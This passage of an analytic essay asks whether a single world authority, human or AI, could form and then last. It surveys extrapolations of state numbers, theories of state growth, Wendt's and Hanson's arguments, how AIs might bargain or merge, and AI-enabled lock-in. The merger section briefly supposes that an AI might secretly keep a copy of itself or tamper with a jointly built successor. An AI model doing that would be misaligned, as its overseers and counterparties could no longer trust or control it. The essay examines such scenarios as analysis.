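The first halves every 365 years or so and reaches one around the year 3800. The second halves about every 870 years and reaches one around 4300. Taagepera treated these as the dates by which a single world state would have a 50% chance of existing. The actual land figures have differed from the curve by up to a factor of ten. Even if N were a tenth of the curve's value, it would not reach one until about 2600, so he considered a world state highly unlikely before then.

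The land curve accounts for 90% of the variation in the data and the population curve for 68%. These fits are less impressive than they sound, because almost any smooth falling curve will fit a series that has fallen for five thousand years. The projected date also depends on the guess about early villages. A constant rate of decline from a million units in 3200 BC to 24 in 1995 would reach a single unit around 3550. If the starting figure were 100,000, which Taagepera gives as a possible lower limit, the date would be about 3980.

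He later extended the work with Miroslav Nemčok. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), their curves for the effective number of states fall to one around 3700 when measured by land and around 5000 when measured by population. A companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), projects the share of the largest state, which would have all the land by about 4400 and all the people by about 5300. The book containing both chapters, *More People, Fewer States* (2024), gives a combined date of 4600, the average of these four dates. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch quotes 4616 in his review of the book, presumably the same average before rounding.

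However, a state that had all the land would also have all the people, so all four curves should reach their endpoints in the same year. Taagepera built this requirement into his 1997 model. He reasoned that the population number must lie between 1, if nearly everybody lived in one fertile valley under one ruler, and the land number, if people were divided among states as evenly as land. Without further information, he took the geometric mean of those limits, which makes the population number the square root of the land number. Both numbers then reach 1 together, around 3980 in the version of his 1997 curves that follows this rule. Taagepera and Nemčok still find that the square-root rule roughly describes the past. Their four dates therefore estimate the same event, but they differ by 1,600 years, which is almost as long as the time from now until the earliest date.

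Other researchers extrapolated from different measurements. In 1967, the anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated a 50% chance of a world state by 2200, partly because he assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. Louis Marano (1973) projected the area of the largest empire, and Carneiro (1978) the number of political units. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data: An Exercise in Archaeomancy*, used codings of political integration for 289 archaeological traditions.

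| Projection | What it extends | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll | Sizes of historical empires | 2200 (even chance) |
| Carneiro | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Marano | Area of the largest empire, growing exponentially | 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number of states, falling exponentially | 3800 by land, 4300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number and share of the largest state | 3700 to 5300, average 4600 |
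| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration over 12,000 years, on a quadratic curve | By 5000 |

Carneiro's date of 2300 requires the decline in the number of political units to speed up a great deal. If the number kept falling at the constant percentage rate that would take it from half a million in 1500 BC to 193 today, it would reach one only around 4350. Over the past century, the number of states has risen.

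The choice of curve can matter more than the data. In earlier work, Taagepera fitted the area of the largest state with a logistic curve, which approaches the total land area but never reaches it. It therefore gives no date for a world state, whereas an exponential curve does. The largest state has never held much more than a quarter of the land, so there are no observations from the range where the two curves differ most. The exponential curve must also fail eventually, because it keeps falling below one, which an effective number cannot do.

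An effective number of one is also not quite the same as a singleton. If one state held 70% of the land and thirty others held 1% each, N would be about 2. The large state might be able to stop the others from ever threatening it, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense long before the projected dates. Conversely, a state could cover the whole world and soon collapse. The median large polity in Taagepera's data spent 130 years at more than half its peak size, and that figure has not changed in five thousand years.

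### Why states grew

Projecting a trend forward requires a reason to expect it to continue, so it matters what made states larger. Carneiro argued that they grew through war in places where the losers could not leave. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose farming produced more per unit of land and labour than that of the Inca. Yet the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled about ten million, so a food surplus was not enough to create a state. A defeated village in Amazonia could move away and clear another patch of forest, but one in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, had to stay and submit. By winning such wars, villages there grew into chiefdoms and then into states.

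The Nile valley and the Valley of Mexico fit this theory well, but the Maya lowlands have no such barriers. Carneiro therefore added that rich resources could draw people into an area until neighbouring villages hemmed one another in. This addition explains the exceptions but leaves fewer cases that could prove the theory wrong. In *Circumscription Theory*, Zinkina et al. (2016) checked the theory against data from many cultures. They found, as Widdowson reports in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, that village-level societies almost never conquer one another. Small societies do plunder their neighbours, and Widdowson suggests that people may have accepted a common authority to end the plunder. If so, the first step towards larger polities was at least partly voluntary.

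*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) also treats war as the driving force, but emphasizes competition between groups. Larger and more cohesive groups tend to defeat smaller and more divided ones, so the habits and institutions that hold large groups together spread. People can keep track of only about 150 personal relationships, but hierarchy gets around this limit because each leader has to deal only with a superior and a few subordinates. In six historical empires, each unit had eight subordinate units on average. At that ratio, nine layers of government above villages of 300 people would be more than enough for today's eight billion, so the structure itself does not prevent a single hierarchy from governing the whole world.

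A simulation of villages on a map tested whether the theory was coherent. Each year the head of every polity decided whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and subordinates rebelled if they expected to win. When war was rare, polities grew to two or three levels of hierarchy and then fell back to single villages. When war was frequent, they reached six or more levels and conquered large parts of the map before breaking up.

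Turchin also tested the theory on 65 empires that covered more than a million square kilometres and peaked before 1800. There are no worldwide records of how intense wars were, so he used frontiers between farmers and nomadic herders as a substitute. More than 90% of the empires arose in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. The exceptions were the Khmer, Inca, Roman and Carolingian empires, and perhaps Lithuania-Poland. The belt also had horses and open country, which made it easier to move armies and messages, so the test cannot separate the effect of frequent war from the effect of easy travel.

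In 2022, Turchin and colleagues compared 17 possible causes of social complexity using Seshat, a databank that codes the features of hundreds of past societies. The best-supported model combined more productive farming with better military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. This is stronger evidence than the map of empires because the study tested rival explanations against one another. But it isn't independent of the other modern tests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat, so an error in the databank could affect most of them.

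Communication sets another limit, because a ruler cannot govern a province whose news arrives too late. Taagepera and Nemčok divide history into the ages of Runner, Rider and Engineer empires, according to how fast messages travelled. The clearest break came between 650 and 500 BC. Before 650 BC the effective number of states by land never fell below 8,000, and after 500 BC it never rose above 1,300. The Persians had set up relay stations for messengers, and rulers were learning to give governors real power without letting them become independent princes. China later divided authority over each province among three officials, who watched one another.

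The break after 1600, which Taagepera associates with the compass and later the telegraph, is less certain. It appears in the land figures mainly because large states broke up into fewer pieces, and it doesn't appear in the population figures. The timing of both breaks fits the theory, but Taagepera identified them in the same data the theory is meant to explain. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* offers a separate check, based on Seshat. Societies typically grew in scale first, then improved their record-keeping and economic institutions, and only then grew much further.

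In *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues look at the sequence of largest states rather than the average trend. In any group of interacting polities, the largest one repeatedly grows and declines. Occasionally one becomes much larger than any before it. They call this an upsweep if later states match the new size, and a surge if the largest state shrinks back to the old level. In a collapse, the largest state falls well below its usual low point. In *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010) report 24 upsweeps in five regions since the early Bronze Age, which account for the whole long-term trend.

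The states behind the upsweeps often came from the edge of the old centre of power. Assyria, Persia, Macedon, Rome and the early Caliphate all conquered older and richer neighbours. One proposed reason is that a state on the edge doesn't have to defend its rear, and another is that life on a hostile frontier makes people more cohesive. In 2016, *The SETPOL Framework*, by Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues, still listed testing such causes as future work. But so many of the great conquerors began as followers that the pattern counts against expecting a technological leader to go on to rule.

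### China and Europe

China and Europe had broadly similar technology for much of their history but very different numbers of states. Turchin and Gavrilets count fourteen unifications of China since the Shang era, some of them partial. Western Europe has had no state as large and lasting since Rome. Charlemagne's empire united much of it around 800 but soon broke up, and by the end of the ninth century France alone contained at least 29 independent polities. A hundred years later it had 55.

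Chase-Dunn and colleagues compared the largest states in the two regions from 1500 BC onwards. The Han empire rose before Rome and declined before it. China later recovered under the Tang while Europe stayed divided, a split the historian Walter Scheidel calls the first great divergence.

Turchin and Gavrilets attribute the difference to the steppe. All but one of China's unifications started in the north, near the frontier with the nomads, whereas Western Europe was largely sheltered from them. New states did arise along other frontiers in Europe, such as the one between Rome and the Germanic tribes. But conflict there was less intense, which they argue made the states smaller. Rome is hard to explain this way, since it built one of the largest empires of its time without a steppe frontier.

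Chase-Dunn and Inoue stress trade instead. The Dutch and later the British grew rich from commerce, finance and distant colonies. They had little to gain from conquering their neighbours and would have lost a lot if another state had done so, so they organized and paid for coalitions against would-be conquerors, including Napoleon. This may explain why Europe stayed divided after 1600, but it doesn't explain why Europe had already been divided for a thousand years.

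With only two regions to compare, it is hard to say which explanation is right, but the contrast shows that technology alone doesn't determine how many states there are. For many centuries, one end of Eurasia had a single empire and the other had dozens of kingdoms, though their weapons and means of communication were similar. If the outcome depends on geography and on whether rivals form coalitions, the next transition could also leave either one dominant agent or many.

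### The reversal of the twentieth century

In 1820 the world had about 125 countries. A century later, colonial conquest and national unification had left about 54. The United Nations now has 193 members. The effective number of countries by land area was lowest around 1925, at 9, when the British Empire was at its peak. It rose to 19 by 1990 as the colonial empires dissolved, and then to 24 when the Soviet Union broke up.

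Chase-Dunn and colleagues think decolonization hides the long-term trend, because each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans. The land figures are consistent with this. Taagepera's curve gives about 29 for 1995, so the world was still slightly more concentrated than the curve predicts, even after the empires broke up. The rise from 9 to 24 is small compared with the fluctuations of earlier periods.

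The population figures are much less favourable. The curve gives an effective number of about 6 states for 1995, but the actual number was 15, a value the curve had passed around the year 900. The effective number fell to about 5 around AD 100, returned to about 5 after 1800, and then tripled. So there has been no lasting concentration of people into fewer states for nineteen centuries, partly because the population of the rest of the world has grown faster than that of China, which had 37% of humanity in 1800 and 21% in 1995.

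The two measures diverge because much of the growth in area came from land where hardly anyone lived. The Mongols gained much of the steppe, and the British Empire included the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. As Taagepera points out, states have now claimed nearly all such land outside Antarctica, so any state that sets a new size record on Earth will have to take populated territory from other states or merge with them. The past rate of growth in area is therefore a poor guide to the future, and the population figures are probably a better measure of how far people have come under common rule.

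Taking territory has also become harder. Gleditsch objects that Taagepera and Nemčok leave out the norm against conquest that took hold after 1945. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown much since then, and he considers further splits more likely than large expansions. Russia has challenged the norm in Ukraine, but the territory it had seized there by 2025 would add less than 1% to its area. If war drove the growth of states, as the best-supported theories hold, a lasting decline in conquest would remove the main reason to expect the trend to continue. But the norm has held for only about eighty years of a five-thousand-year record, and it could weaken.

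Even if conquest resumed, it might not unite the whole world. Turchin and Gavrilets argue that people have always united against somebody else, and a world state would have no outside enemy to hold it together. They expect it would quickly split unless people found a new basis for cooperation. Chase-Dunn and Inoue disagree. They point out that population pressure, new technology and internal conflict have also helped to form states, and that preventing war could itself be a reason to create a world state. No one can test either view directly, since every large state so far has had neighbours. But the disagreement is about the last step to a world state, and extrapolating the fitted curves means assuming that this step is like the earlier ones.

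Polities have grown larger over the long term, though this growth has sometimes reversed. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in social complexity have been more common than decreases, but that societies have often shrunk when they failed to develop institutions that could control a larger area.

### Past transitions and a fast one

Farming, metal weapons and industry each made larger states possible, but none of them left one ruler of the world. The largest states held up to 1% of the world's land in the age of Egypt, 4% to 18% at their successive peaks after iron and cavalry spread, and 27% in the industrial age. After three transitions without a world ruler, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, still gives a one in five chance that the next transition will leave one.

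Of the three transitions, only industry was really a trial, because nobody could have conquered the whole world before ships connected it. Light cavalry changed the balance of power in the Middle East around 600 BC and did the same in China about 400 years later. There, according to Taagepera, the state of Qin used it to conquer all its rivals. So a new military technology did help produce a single ruler within the region Qin's armies could reach, although Qin's rule soon collapsed. If industry is the only transition that counts, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance that the next transition will produce a world ruler. That isn't a serious forecast, but with only one trial, the absence of past world rulers is weak evidence against a future one.

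Technology spread slowly, but growth was slow too, so early leaders gained a smaller advantage than their long leads might suggest. At Hanson's rate of one doubling every 909 years under farming, a lead of 400 years would make an economy only 1.36 times as productive. Cavalry gave a much larger advantage in battle, but its owners could not quickly turn it into overwhelming wealth. Industry brought faster growth and shorter leads, and even Britain, at the height of its lead, produced less than a tenth of world output. No past transition combined a lead of months with an economy that doubled in weeks.

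The record therefore supports a very slow rate of political merger. If the long-run trend by land area continued, the effective number of polities would fall from 24 to about 23.5 in ten years. By population, the record since AD 100 does not support a decline. Taagepera and Nemčok consider a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000. Merger by the old methods thus adds almost nothing to the chance of a singleton in the next few centuries, though it could still add something to the chance that one forms "eventually", as Bostrom puts it.

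Individual states can grow much faster than the average rate, however. Genghis Khan's empire grew from 4 million square kilometres in 1206 to 13.5 million in 1227, doubling about every twelve years. At that pace, a state the size of present-day Russia would need about 35 years to cover all the land outside Antarctica, and it would face opponents with nuclear weapons. So there is no historical precedent for one state taking over the world within a few years. But the trend doesn't show that this is impossible, because it comes from centuries in which no state could improve its abilities a hundredfold before its neighbours had time to copy them.

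## Unification by agreement or converging values

A civilization can end up with a single dominant agent even if no competitor defeats the others. States or machines might set up a common authority because each expects to do better under it, or they might come to want the same things and have little left to fight over. Both remain possible even if technology spreads too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead.

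### Dangers that no state can handle alone

Bostrom describes problems that a single authority could solve but competing powers might not. They include arms races, a rush to colonize space that would use up shared resources, and a breakthrough that lets one state or small group take most of the world's wealth. An authority founded before such a breakthrough could share the benefits more evenly than one founded by the winner. He expects such problems, or a catastrophe, to build support for a common authority, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

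The wars made governments willing to try new institutions, but not to give up their power to block decisions. Most League decisions needed unanimity, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its actions. The American plan to remove that veto for atomic weapons failed soon after the deadliest war in history. So far, catastrophes have led governments only to create forums, though a worse one might persuade them to go further.

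Governments may also be able to deal with shared dangers without an authority above them, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues. Guive Assadi gives two examples in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day and watched one another for cheating. These examples are less reassuring about arms races, because a fisher who cheats gains a few extra fish, while a state that secretly breaks a ban on a decisive weapon might gain control of the others.

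### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) made a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. To create one, states would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own armies and local politics. A completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

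Part of Wendt's argument is that states that distrust each other compete to build better weapons, which makes war more destructive and favours larger political units. Gunpowder and artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords, and no state's borders can now protect its people from nuclear missiles. Wendt takes much of this from the political theorist Daniel Deudney but doesn't think it is enough to unite states. States that can deter one another may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. And even if all would be safer under a common authority, each may be afraid to submit to one before the others do.

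Wendt therefore adds a desire for recognition, which means having others accept you as an independent person or group with rights. He argues that people who lack recognition eventually struggle for it, so any order that denies it to them is unstable. As long as states are sovereign, each can decide on its own to kill foreigners, so nobody's recognition is secure. He expects the struggle for recognition to move the world through five stages.

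| Stage | How states treat one another | Why Wendt thinks it cannot last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | One conquers the others, or they wear each other out |
| Society of states | As rivals that accept each other's sovereignty but fight limited wars | Wars get costlier, and citizens don't want to die in them |
| World society | As neighbours that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
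| Collective security | As allies that defend one another | Any member can leave and rearm |
| World state | As members under one enforceable authority | He expects it to last |

The great powers are the main obstacle to a world state, since they are already rich and fairly safe. Wendt answers that destructive weapons will spread until small states and armed groups can threaten them too, and sharing power will then be the better option for them. In a draft from January 2003, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

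But great powers can also try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and eighty years after the first atomic bomb only nine states have them. Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in his argument. An alliance that gave its members nearly everything they wanted might remain an alliance.

The theory is also hard to test. Wendt counts the long decline in the number of independent polities as evidence for it. He also counts decolonization, which raised the number, because peoples who have won recognition can later join a larger union willingly. If both mergers and splits support the theory, and setbacks only delay the outcome, it is unclear what would count against it.

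Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that Wendt both relies on human choice and neglects it. In Wendt's account, people's struggles drive the process, but their choices can't change where it ends. Shannon thought that calling a world state inevitable drew attention away from the conditions that might make one possible. Wendt's article allows for many paths to a world state, but this supports his claim of inevitability only if every other possible end point is unstable. Without that assumption, he has described one way a world state could form but given no reason to be sure that it will.

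### A ruling class with no founding treaty

In Wendt's last stage, states knowingly hand over their sovereignty. Hanson thinks a world government could form without anybody deciding to found one. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he asks why competing countries regulate so much alike, when one country should gain by allowing a useful technology that another restricts. Most countries have followed similar policies on nuclear power, aircraft, radio frequencies and human cloning. In early 2020, public-health authorities that had planned to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones suddenly changed course, and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks.

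Hanson's explanation is that elites around the world talk until they agree, and regulators then follow. A regulator who does something unusual and fails gets far more blame than one who fails along with everybody else. He compares this to a band of foragers, who gossip about a problem until they agree and then go along with the consensus to avoid losing status.

*The Coming World Ruling Class* forecasts that an integrated elite will become the worldwide judge of which leaders and policies are "serious", though this may take centuries. Hanson observes that a single stable group usually runs a firm, a club or a small town, while large democracies split into two camps. The world once had many competing nations, then two blocs, and since the Cold War a single dominant coalition. In Forethought's scenario, the company that builds the first AGI could also become a government without meaning to,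 but it would do this by getting ahead of everyone else.

Similar rules don't prove that there is a ruling elite. Hanson himself relays the suggestion that the first few countries able to use a new technology set the rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere copy them. One of his readers thought that regulators were responding to public pressure after accidents. There are also exceptions. Sweden kept its primary schools and restaurants open in the spring of 2020, and France has long produced most of its electricity from nuclear power.

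Fear of blame may be enough to align rules on cloning but not to make a state give up a weapon. AI would be a better test, and elites disagree about it. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

Hanson also doubts that unity of this kind would last. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* he argues that cultures improve by competing, so a single world culture would decay until others replaced it. According to *Beware Competent World Govt*, present forms of government aren't competent enough to run the world, and a world government created soon probably wouldn't survive. He thinks futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose policies, might make a world government competent enough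 to last. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he worries that such a government would stop people from settling other stars.

### How machines might bargain and merge

Advanced machines might find it easier to unite than people do. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Companies that merge avoid this, but must keep supervising managers and staff whose interests differ from the owners'. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid both costs by building a third AI with the goal

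U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each of the original AIs, A and B, and w is the weight they agree to give A's goal. Both AIs would check the new machine while it was being built, then transfer everything they owned to it. Dai thought any society of AIs might merge into a singleton this way.

Suppose A and B both claim 100 units of energy. They agree that A would have a 60% chance of winning a war for all of it, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. They could instead divide the energy 60–40 and spend 5 units each on guarding their shares, or they could merge.

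| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Guarded division | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Merger that serves the two goals 60–40 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both do best by merging, but a weight of 0.6 doesn't always produce a 60–40 division. If every unit of energy is equally valuable to each AI, the merged machine will spend all 100 units on A's goal, where a unit counts for 0.6 rather than 0.4, and B would never agree to that. The weights do give a 60–40 division if each AI values energy logarithmically, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Otherwise the two would have to write the division into the new machine's goal.

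They also need to agree roughly on who would win. Let R be the size of the resource, p_A and p_B each side's estimate of its own chance of victory, and c_A and c_B the costs of fighting. A division that both sides prefer to war exists only if

R(p_A + p_B − 1) < c_A + c_B

In the example, the left side is zero and the right side is 20. If each party thought it had a 70% chance of winning, the left side would be 40. Each party would then demand at least 60 of the 100 units, so no division could satisfy both.

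Honest rivals may be unable to correct such a disagreement. Assadi points out that if the United States tried to prove its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, it would find it hard to avoid revealing something useful to an attacker. Cryptographic methods that prove a statement without disclosing the evidence might help, as might reliable lie detectors. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi sees no basis for great confidence either way.

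Even if both sides agree on the odds, the stronger side may demand more later. Suppose A accepts 60 units and uses them to raise its chance of winning a second war to 80%. It could then expect 70 units from fighting, so it would demand a new division. An 80–20 split would leave B with less than the 30 it could have expected from fighting at the start. B may therefore choose to fight immediately, although both would gain from a bargain that A could be trusted to keep.

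A complete merger would solve this, because neither side would have anything left to fight with. But an AI might hide a copy of itself, or tamper with the machine they were building. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look legitimate while helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. AIs built like today's might find each other even harder to check, since they may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

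Assadi also discusses partial remedies. Each side could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement, or the two could build robots together to enforce it. Dai suggested that minds unable to merge could rewrite their goals to match, with a trusted third party to check. But he noted that this process might stop when only two blocs were left, because there would be no third party.

A merger also requires that the AIs control what they propose to transfer. A system owned by a company or a government can't give away its owner's data centres or army. Until AIs hold such power themselves, their owners would have to approve a merger, and the owners would face the same problems of trust that states face now.

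Agents with the same values would have less to bargain over. Assadi considers several reasons why values might converge. Many political disagreements may be about facts, and could shrink as evidence improves. If there are moral truths, people may discover them as they discover physics. Even if there aren't, careful reflection might lead everyone to similar conclusions. People who are rich may also have less reason to fight over more wealth.

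Assadi treats these only as possibilities. The agents would also have to want the same outcome for the world, and agents with the same kind of goal may not. Two rulers who each value their own power above everything else have similar values, but they have strong reason to fight because each wants to be the one in power.

### When competition decides instead

If agents neither agree nor converge, competition may take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an "evolutionary future". His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Digital minds that could copy themselves might change in a similar way, with the best workers multiplying no matter what else they lost.

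Modern life may make competition look less important than it is. Rich societies can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes before competition can eliminate the less effective institutions. If growth and invention eventually stop, competitive pressure could return.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before farmers had ships able to reach them. He argues that without any of these it is hard to see how people could choose their future, so

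P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who put these at 60%, 70% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, provided that humanity survives and keeps control of its machines. Assadi gives no figures himself, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will exist.

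If Assadi is right, Tomasik goes too far in treating a singleton as the only protection against such a future, because a defensive advantage would protect many independent communities without uniting them. Coordination is harder to classify. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), and a worldwide confederation would raise the same question.

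In his view, international bodies would amount to a world government once they could enforce their own decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are trying to build a bomb, but it can't use force against them.

### AI agreements in late 2026

Governments are discussing common rules for AI, as Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect when a shared danger becomes more obvious. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could begin by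 agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the most advanced systems needed common baselines and common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

So far this is only a request. Xinhua also reports that the summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to be able to develop and use AI as they choose. Her position is compatible with shared safety rules, but far from accepting an authority that could decide who builds what.

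President Donald Trump brought together leading executives in September 2026, and they signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly about self-regulation. If the US government made the agreement's terms compulsory, it would have more control over American companies but no more authority over other countries.

Neither the UN's request nor the American agreement can compel a state to do anything, while a singleton must be able to stop every threat to its supremacy. Even if governments adopted everything Guterres asked for, the result would probably resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, with agreed standards and independent checks but no force of its own. That agency, founded in 1957, did not prevent North Korea from building a bomb.

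## Whether one agent could stay in control across space and time

An agent that takes over still has to stay in control, and human rulers of large territories have seldom managed that for long. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable, which would require it to avoid whatever ended those rulers' control.

Some empires broke up over the succession. Alexander's generals fought over his conquests after he died in 323 BC, and Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire in 843. Rebels overthrew the Qin dynasty within four years of its founder's death. Assyria fell to outside rivals, the Babylonians and Medes, who captured its capital in 612 BC. The Soviet Union broke up without an invasion, partly because its last leaders no longer wanted what its founders had wanted.

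The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the key to how long totalitarian states last. In an excerpt published by Econlib (2005), he writes that such a state needs successors who still believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut those influences out. Bostrom notes that when a state is badly run, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and foreign successes may inspire reform, but a singleton would face none of these pressures. He thinks one could last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

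Hanson suspects that a government without rivals would decay anyway. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that large software systems become so entangled that their owners eventually replace them, that legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, and that older firms grow more slowly. He also cites a 2023 study in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged. But software rots partly because the hardware and customers around it keep changing, and Hanson writes in *Our Likely Future Filter* that once innovation runs out, a world government would only need to maintain its capacities. Decay is therefore most dangerous to a singleton in its early years, while technology is still changing fast.

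### Minds, goals and police that don't wear out

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that general AI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They make no claim about how likely this is.

Copyable minds would solve the problem of succession. An AI doesn't age, and its operators can store an exact copy. If the running version starts to reason differently, they can restart it from the stored one. They can also ask the stored mind what an unclear rule meant, even a million years after it wrote the rule. This works only if the original mind was loyal and competent, and if something reliable decides when to restart it. A restarted mind also lacks everything the running version learned after the copy was made, so it may be unable to handle current problems.

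An agent could protect its goals with error correction, by storing several copies and repairing any that differ from the majority. If there are 11 copies, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance that six or more go wrong together is about one in two quadrillion. To keep the failures independent, the copies must be far enough apart that no single accident or intruder can reach most of them. The goals must also be something one can write down. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, points out that future AI may be a society of interacting parts whose aims emerge from the whole, as they do in a human brain or an economy, in which case there would be no single file to protect.

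Automated enforcement could stop revolts. Every past ruler depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, whereas machine police might have no aims besides their orders. Tomasik quotes Christiano's remark that AI avoids the usual principal-agent problem because the principal designed the agent to specification. This assumes that designers can get what they specify. The machines would also have to be stronger than anyone they police, and have no shared weakness that would let a rebel turn them all against the ruler at once.

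Holden Karnofsky had relied on an earlier version of the lock-in argument, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists it among the weak points of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Tomasik compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around long enough may drop in and stay there, but it may never reach the hole. He leans toward thinking that goal preservation is hard, and expects a lot of drift before anyone achieves it.

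A singleton whose aims drift would still be one agent if all its parts changed together, though its founders might strongly object to the new aims. It would split only if some parts changed and others didn't, and distance makes it harder for them to change together.

### How distance weakens control

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is a little over four light years away, so a message and its reply take about eight and a half years. An exchange across the whole galaxy would take up to about 200,000 years. An exchange with a star 65 light years away takes 130 years, which is how long Taagepera's median polity stayed near its peak. Only a few thousand of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars are that close. For a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, the wait for a reply from Proxima would be like 8,500 years.

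Sending troops is slower still. If a colony d light years away rebels, and the government's ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, then

years until the fleet arrives = d + d/v

A signal from a colony 25 light years away would take 25 years to reach the government, and ships sent in response at half the speed of light would take another 50. If the colony's economy doubled every 15 years, it would grow to 32 times its original size over those 75 years. The government also could not easily starve the colony out. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that a settlement on Mars could receive supplies from Earth about every 26 months, but interstellar missions would have to be self-sufficient.

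*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) concludes that a single interstellar ruler could not control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime, because cultures beyond that distance would change faster than they could coordinate. This limit depends on how long the ruler lives and how quickly the culture changes. For a machine that lasted a million years without changing its aims, the limit would be ten times the width of the galaxy. The case for rule over great distances therefore depends on whether aims can be locked in for that long.

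Even an immortal ruler would lose contact with distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy too late will never reach us. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilization spreads at more than about 26% of the speed of light, it will never be able to signal its home galaxy from most of the volume it finally occupies.

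A civilization could avoid these delays by not spreading out. Reiss (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, proposes moving everybody onto ships that travel at very nearly the speed of light. Time aboard would pass slowly compared with time on the planets, so a journey of centuries might feel like a few years, and no home civilization would age while the travellers were away. The scheme holds a civilization together only while everyone stays with the ships, because anyone who stopped at a star would have thousands of years to develop alone while far less time passed aboard.

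### When copies count as one agent

Under Bostrom's broad definition, parts that share values can count as one agent even if they never exchange orders. Copies of one machine could meet this definition more easily than people could, because each copy would know how the others reason and could predict what they would do without waiting centuries to hear from them.

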